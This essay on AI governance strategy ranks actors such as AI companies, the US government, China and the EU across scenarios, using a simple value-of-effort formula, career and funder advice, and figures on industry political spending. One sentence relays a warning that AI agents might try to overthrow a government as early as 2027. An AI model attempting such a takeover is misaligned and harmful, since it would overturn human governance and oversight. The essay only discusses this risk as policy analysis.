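When many developers are similarly advanced, a voluntary pause needs all of them. Suppose each has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two developers but only 43% with eight. Real companies watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but each extra developer could still refuse. Governments that can bind many companies at once therefore matter more, including the EU if the companies want to sell there.

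Capable open-weight models change the ranking again, because nobody can recall them after release. The people who fix software flaws become more important, as do companies that make synthetic DNA and can refuse suspicious orders. University researchers also become more important, because they can study a published model without its developer's permission.

In 2026 the leading companies were still close to each other, and the best Chinese and open-weight models were probably months behind. AI-driven research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, but the figures from Anthropic don't show this yet. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, which might help explain why the estimated speed-up is smaller when the analysis includes other companies' models.

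### If the armed forces run it

Companies might also lose their leading role to a military or intelligence programme. In the United States, the defence secretary, the National Security Agency, DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, would gain the most influence. Most members of Congress would know very little about the work, but those on the defence and intelligence committees could question officials in secret and cut their budgets. In China, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, would matter more than the Cyberspace Administration.

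The EU would almost drop out of the ranking. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* describes this as a structural problem, because member states keep their own security services and coordinate them poorly. It says European testing standards could spread to military laboratories if they became normal across the field, but reports no known precedent. One commenter argued more broadly that the EU does best when states cooperate, and that a frightening shift in the balance of power would push them back towards rivalry.

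Some smaller states would keep a role in a secret American programme, which would still need chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Washington might also share part of the work with Britain and Australia, which already exchange intelligence with it. A state that offered only customers or diplomatic skill would have little to contribute.

Companies would keep more influence if the programme bought models through Pentagon contracts, because a developer could still refuse the terms, as Anthropic did. If the government instead trained models in its own laboratories, developers would mostly lose that choice. Employees would have less influence in both cases, because they could go to prison for publishing classified information. Security clearance requirements would also exclude most foreigners, including many of the people who now build American AI.

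### How much of the disagreement this explains

Much of the disagreement about slow work, such as new laws, new agencies and long careers, could come from different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone who accepts the AI Futures forecast should doubt that most of this work will take effect in time, while someone who expects AGI in 2050 has time for nearly all of it. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since AI could automate AI research before it could replace lawyers or accountants. But the AI Futures group's hardest milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's, and the group still gives it a 35–65% chance of being reached before 2028. The institute's panel also answered months before METR published its report, so some panelists may have changed their forecasts since.

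Forecast dates explain much less of the disagreement over whether to approach company leaders or the White House, because shorter timelines make both more important. They also don't explain why Trump refused to slow down in September, because he could accept the shortest forecast in the table and still think the United States has to win.

People with very different forecasts can also want the same thing from the same actor. Naam wants AI companies to publish far more about how well AI works inside them, while the AI Futures group wants an industry-wide pause. A law that made companies report on their internal AI research would help Naam if progress is slow and give the AI Futures group better evidence for a pause if progress is fast.

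The table compares each condition with its opposite. "More" means that an actor's decisions would matter more, not that an outsider could change them.

| Actor | Transformative AI within a few years | Best AI kept for internal use | Many close rivals and strong open-weight models | Military route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | More: their leaders can act within days | More: they alone control the models | Less: one company's restraint achieves little | Less: the state directs or replaces them |
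| US government | More for the president and agencies, less for a Congress that starts from scratch | Mixed: it can restrict chips but may not know what the models do | More: it can bind most of the leading developers at once | More: it runs or buys the programme |
| China | Less: its developers are behind and there is little time for a treaty | Mixed: it could steal models, but outsiders could hardly check its own | More: its companies can publish what others hold back | More: its armed forces would probably respond with their own programme |
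| EU | Less for new laws, but the AI Act is already in force | Less: the Act mostly exempts internal use | More: one rule covers every company that sells there | Less: the Act excludes military uses |
| Smaller states | Less: coalitions form slowly, though chip suppliers still count | Less for markets, but developers still need chips | Mixed: more developers want their customers, but they can't recall published models | Less, except for chip suppliers and close US allies |
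| Researchers and employees | More for current staff, less for students | More for staff who see the models, less for academics who can't | More for academics, who can study open models | Less: secrecy limits what they can see and publish |

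## How much one more person or dollar can change

An actor can become more important without becoming easier to influence. The US president matters more if transformative AI arrives in two years, but most people still have no way to reach him. Anyone choosing whom to approach therefore has to estimate both how much an actor's decisions matter and how much a given effort would change them.

A simple formula combines the two estimates. A unit of effort could be a year of one person's work or a fixed sum of money.

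Value of effort on an actor = (sum over scenarios of the scenario's probability × the weight of the actor's decisions in it) × the change in those decisions per unit of effort

The weight is the share of the outcome that depends on the actor. The last term covers both tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the first person to work on influencing an actor usually changes more than the thousandth. The example below uses invented numbers for two scenarios, one fast and led by companies, the other slower and more regulated.

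| Actor | Weight if fast | Weight if slower | Change per unit of effort | Value, fast scenario at 50% | At 80% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| US government | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| EU | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

At equal probabilities, the company's average weight is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The EU's is only 0.125, but each unit of effort there changes three times as much, so the two tie at 0.375.

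The last three columns differ only in the probability of the fast scenario. Raising it to 80% increases the company's figure, because the company has twice as much weight in that scenario as in the other, and reduces the EU's, because the EU has a quarter as much. Lowering the probability to 20% does the reverse. The US government's figure hardly changes because its weight is similar in both scenarios.

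The US government also never comes first, although its average weight at equal probabilities is 0.35, almost the same as the company's. It comes last at equal probabilities because a unit of effort has an effect of only 0.5 there. With an effect of 1.1, it would lead. The EU's rank depends even more on the effect of a unit of effort. If that effect were 1 instead of 3, the EU would come last in all three cases.

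The last term has the least evidence behind it. Forecasters publish and revise dates for advanced AI, but hardly anyone publishes an estimate of how much a year of work changes a government's decisions. The effect may also differ between scenarios. If company leaders in a close race listen half as much as they would otherwise, the company's value at 80% falls from 0.45 to 0.25, barely above the EU's.

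### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice, doesn't publish numbers like these, but it considers the same questions. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggested that the US government may be the single most important actor. Its *AI policy in the US government*, as it stood in June 2026, argues that even fairly junior government staff can make a big difference, because busy decision-makers defer to people they trust. It also argues that policies fail more often because nobody works out the details than because nobody has ideas.

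According to the advice, congressional committee staff tend to write more of the legislation than a member's personal staff do, but their jobs are harder to get. A low-level civil service job is usually a poor start because promotion takes so long. State governments move faster and attract fewer applicants, though a federal law could override their laws. In the formula's terms, a state has less weight than Washington, but the same effort may change more there.

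Timing also affects the advice. Congress can act quickly after a shock, as when it passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. 80,000 Hours says that someone who expects the key AI decisions within three to five years should consider fellowships and congressional jobs ahead of a long degree.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last updated August 2024), 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at these companies in safety research, security and internal policy. It thinks most other jobs there mainly speed up AI development, and it warns against joining mainly to change a company's culture.

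By the autumn of 2026, 80,000 Hours had become more interested in pressuring companies. Its article *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) relays a warning from Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, that AI agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, argued around the same time that staff, journalists and campaigners had achieved a lot with little effort. He also told employees that their chance to organise was shrinking and that some should change jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in return.

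80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, updated in February 2026, calls AI safety one of the most promising careers for people who work on China. It treats the EU and Britain as important to the extent that they host AI labs or influence global regulation. Someone who already speaks Chinese or knows EU law could therefore change more by working on China or the EU than by working in Washington.

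### Where funders see gaps

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These totals exclude its policy grants, so they don't show how it ranks governments against companies.

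Coefficient Giving's statements about policy are less precise. Its open call for AI governance projects closed on January 25, 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It expected its governance funding to keep growing but wanted staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves. The grants directory Granted AI lists company policies, government regulation and international governance among the areas the call covered, so Coefficient seems to have spread its money across actors.

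Coefficient has named policy work in important but neglected countries as one gap. Its appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's governance grants, told 80,000 Hours that the world lacks organisations to investigate AI incidents and check companies' safety claims. He thinks many such projects could get funding if someone were willing to start them. If he's right, one more capable founder would currently help more than one more donor, at least for this kind of work.

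The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, in which Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work, identified 77 organisations, and found that advocacy aimed at getting policies adopted was neglected. This fits what 80,000 Hours says about implementation. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these organisations read each other's work and Coefficient has long been a major funder of 80,000 Hours.

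Rethink Priorities had earlier surveyed specialists about *intermediate goals* in AI governance, meaning changes that would make a good outcome more likely later. In October and November 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker sent the survey to 229 people they thought knew the field, and 107 replied. The main question was how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. The answers can help a funder see which goals specialists would object to, but they measure only approval, and a specialist may approve of a goal that no amount of money would achieve. Respondents also answered just before ChatGPT came out, when most politicians had never thought about the subject.

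### Company money in politics

Companies also spend money to influence governments, and an outsider's effect depends partly on how those companies respond. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes candidates who want strict AI laws. It raised $125 million that year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates on the other side. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 for all its interests, not just AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

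An advocacy group with ten staff might cost $2 million a year. The money Leading the Future received in 2025 would fund such a group for more than 60 years. It is also about eight times the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models. 80,000 Hours puts that budget at around $15 million.

Coefficient's $1 billion is far larger than any of these sums, so people worried about AI risk aren't short of money in general. But most of that money can't be used the way Leading the Future uses its funds, because American law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits how much they can lobby. Even 80,000 Hours, which mostly gives advice, was advertising for a senior lawyer in 2026, partly because it didn't know how much policy work a British charity may take on. An individual can therefore give $1,000 to a campaign, which a foundation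 with $1 billion can't do. However, 80,000 Hours warns that donating to one party can later shut a person out of jobs with the other.

The biggest spender doesn't always win. Much of the industry wanted the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected, and Nvidia's lobbying didn't keep the three chip bills out of the defence package. Money probably works best on details that few voters follow, such as which training runs an audit requirement covers. Wiblin accuses Anthropic of pushing a federal bill that would make dangerous training harder to stop. A public-interest group may get more for its money by employing one person to read such bills closely than by buying television advertising, where a company can outspend it.

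### Who can take the job

The formula gives a unit of effort the same value no matter who makes it, but the US government's figure of 0.5 might be 2 for a former Senate aide and almost zero for a Brazilian engineer. Most federal jobs require American citizenship, and White House jobs usually also require a security clearance, which can take more than a year to get. 80,000 Hours notes that some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents and many think tanks accept foreigners, but these routes are more limited.

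*AI governance career paths for Europeans* points out that national governments in the EU decide most foreign and security policy, so someone who cares mainly about military AI may do better in a defence ministry in Paris or Berlin than in Brussels. Nationality limits this option, since a Maltese citizen has fewer such openings than a French citizen.

Temperament also matters. A researcher who hates Washington's constant networking may burn out within a year, so a high estimate for the US government may not apply to her.

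It also matters who would have taken the job otherwise. If one candidate would do work worth 10 and the next would do work worth 9, hiring the first adds 1 directly, plus whatever the second achieves elsewhere. 80,000 Hours doesn't think people at AI companies are interchangeable, because an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that the companies can't find enough good people. The same reasoning makes it harder to excuse taking a harmful job by saying that somebody else would have done it.

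### Actors that move together

The formula also scores each actor separately, but some outcomes depend on several actors. Suppose AI development slows only if the US and China both agree to it, and a year of work raises the chance that the US agrees from 10% to 15%. If China has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the US, that work raises the chance of a slowdown by half a percentage point. If China's chance is 80%, the same work raises it by four points.

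The two governments' choices aren't independent, either. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks China's own sense of the risks at home would do the most to make Beijing take AI safety more seriously. He put American regulation of American companies second, because accepting that burden would show that Washington is serious. On this view, someone who helps pass a safety law in Congress is also influencing China, so an estimate that counts only the law's effect on American companies is too low.

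One company's policies can also influence other companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable frameworks over the following year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. The people who drafted Anthropic's policy may have changed all three companies by persuading only Anthropic, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have been responding to the same public worries.

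Some of the most useful work doesn't target any particular actor. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company that builds tools to check what AI chips are doing. If the United States and China agreed to a pause next month, he says, they could verify it only by shutting down data centres, which would also stop everyone from using existing models. Better tools would let those models keep running, so both governments would give up much less by pausing. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on this. One more would increase that number by about 2%, though it's hard to say how useful that would be if no agreement is ever reached.

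### When influence backfires

Additional effort can also do harm. Suppose work on an EU rule has a one in five chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Its expected effect falls from 3 to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, and its value at equal probabilities falls from 0.375 to 0.225, well below the company's.

80,000 Hours considers government work riskier than most other work on AI governance. An advocate who ties AI safety to one party can make the other oppose it. A weak law can convince the public that the risks are under control. Governments also take much longer to reverse a bad policy than think tanks take to correct a bad report.

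Working for a company carries a different risk, which is that safety research may also speed up AI development. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique because it makes models do more of what people want. It also made models much better products, and so arguably sped up the field. Specialists still disagree about which safety research of this kind has reduced risk overall.

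Even the effect of slowing down is disputed. 80,000 Hours describes the worry that chips would keep piling up during a delay, so that progress would be faster afterwards and leave less time to study each generation of models. A delay that also limited the supply of chips would avoid much of this problem. This is a reason to check what a proposal restricts before counting support for it as a success.

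Sam Clarke, in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, would put most policy effort into general capacities, such as a government's ability to monitor AI development, because nobody knows which specific rules will turn out well. That approach seems right for most people. A monitoring office is useful in both scenarios in the table and does limited damage if it proves unnecessary. However, it won't stop a dangerous training run by itself, so someone still has to take the risk of proposing a rule that would.

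### Knowing what caused a decision

People usually can't see what their work achieved, so it's hard for them to correct their estimates over time. A congressional aide who spends two years on a testing bill may never find out whether it would have passed without her. Even if she made the difference, the law may not work. 80,000 Hours notes that Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was causing the increase in deaths, which continued until 2022.

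Funders face the same problem with their grants. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, most of the fund's early-stage grants will probably achieve little, and a few big successes should justify the rest. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of a big success. A funder who backs ten independent projects has a 60% chance of seeing no big success, even if every choice was sensible. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the funder picked the wrong actor.

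Well-known successes can mislead in the other direction. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites as an encouraging example the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. The programme is a fair example of how much good a policy can do, but a funder can't use it to estimate how often such efforts succeed, because people write histories of programmes like this one and rarely of the proposals that went nowhere.

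Outsiders can sometimes trace influence through wording, as when Chinese regulators adopted Tencent's term "deep synthesis". Comparing actors can also help. If a group briefs ten state legislators but not ten others with similar views, and mostly the first ten support a bill, the briefings probably had an effect. The evidence is stronger if the group chooses the first ten at random. But few groups would willingly skip half the legislators they hope to persuade when a vote is close, and nobody can run this test on the president, the Politburo or the five leading developers, the actors for whom estimates matter most.
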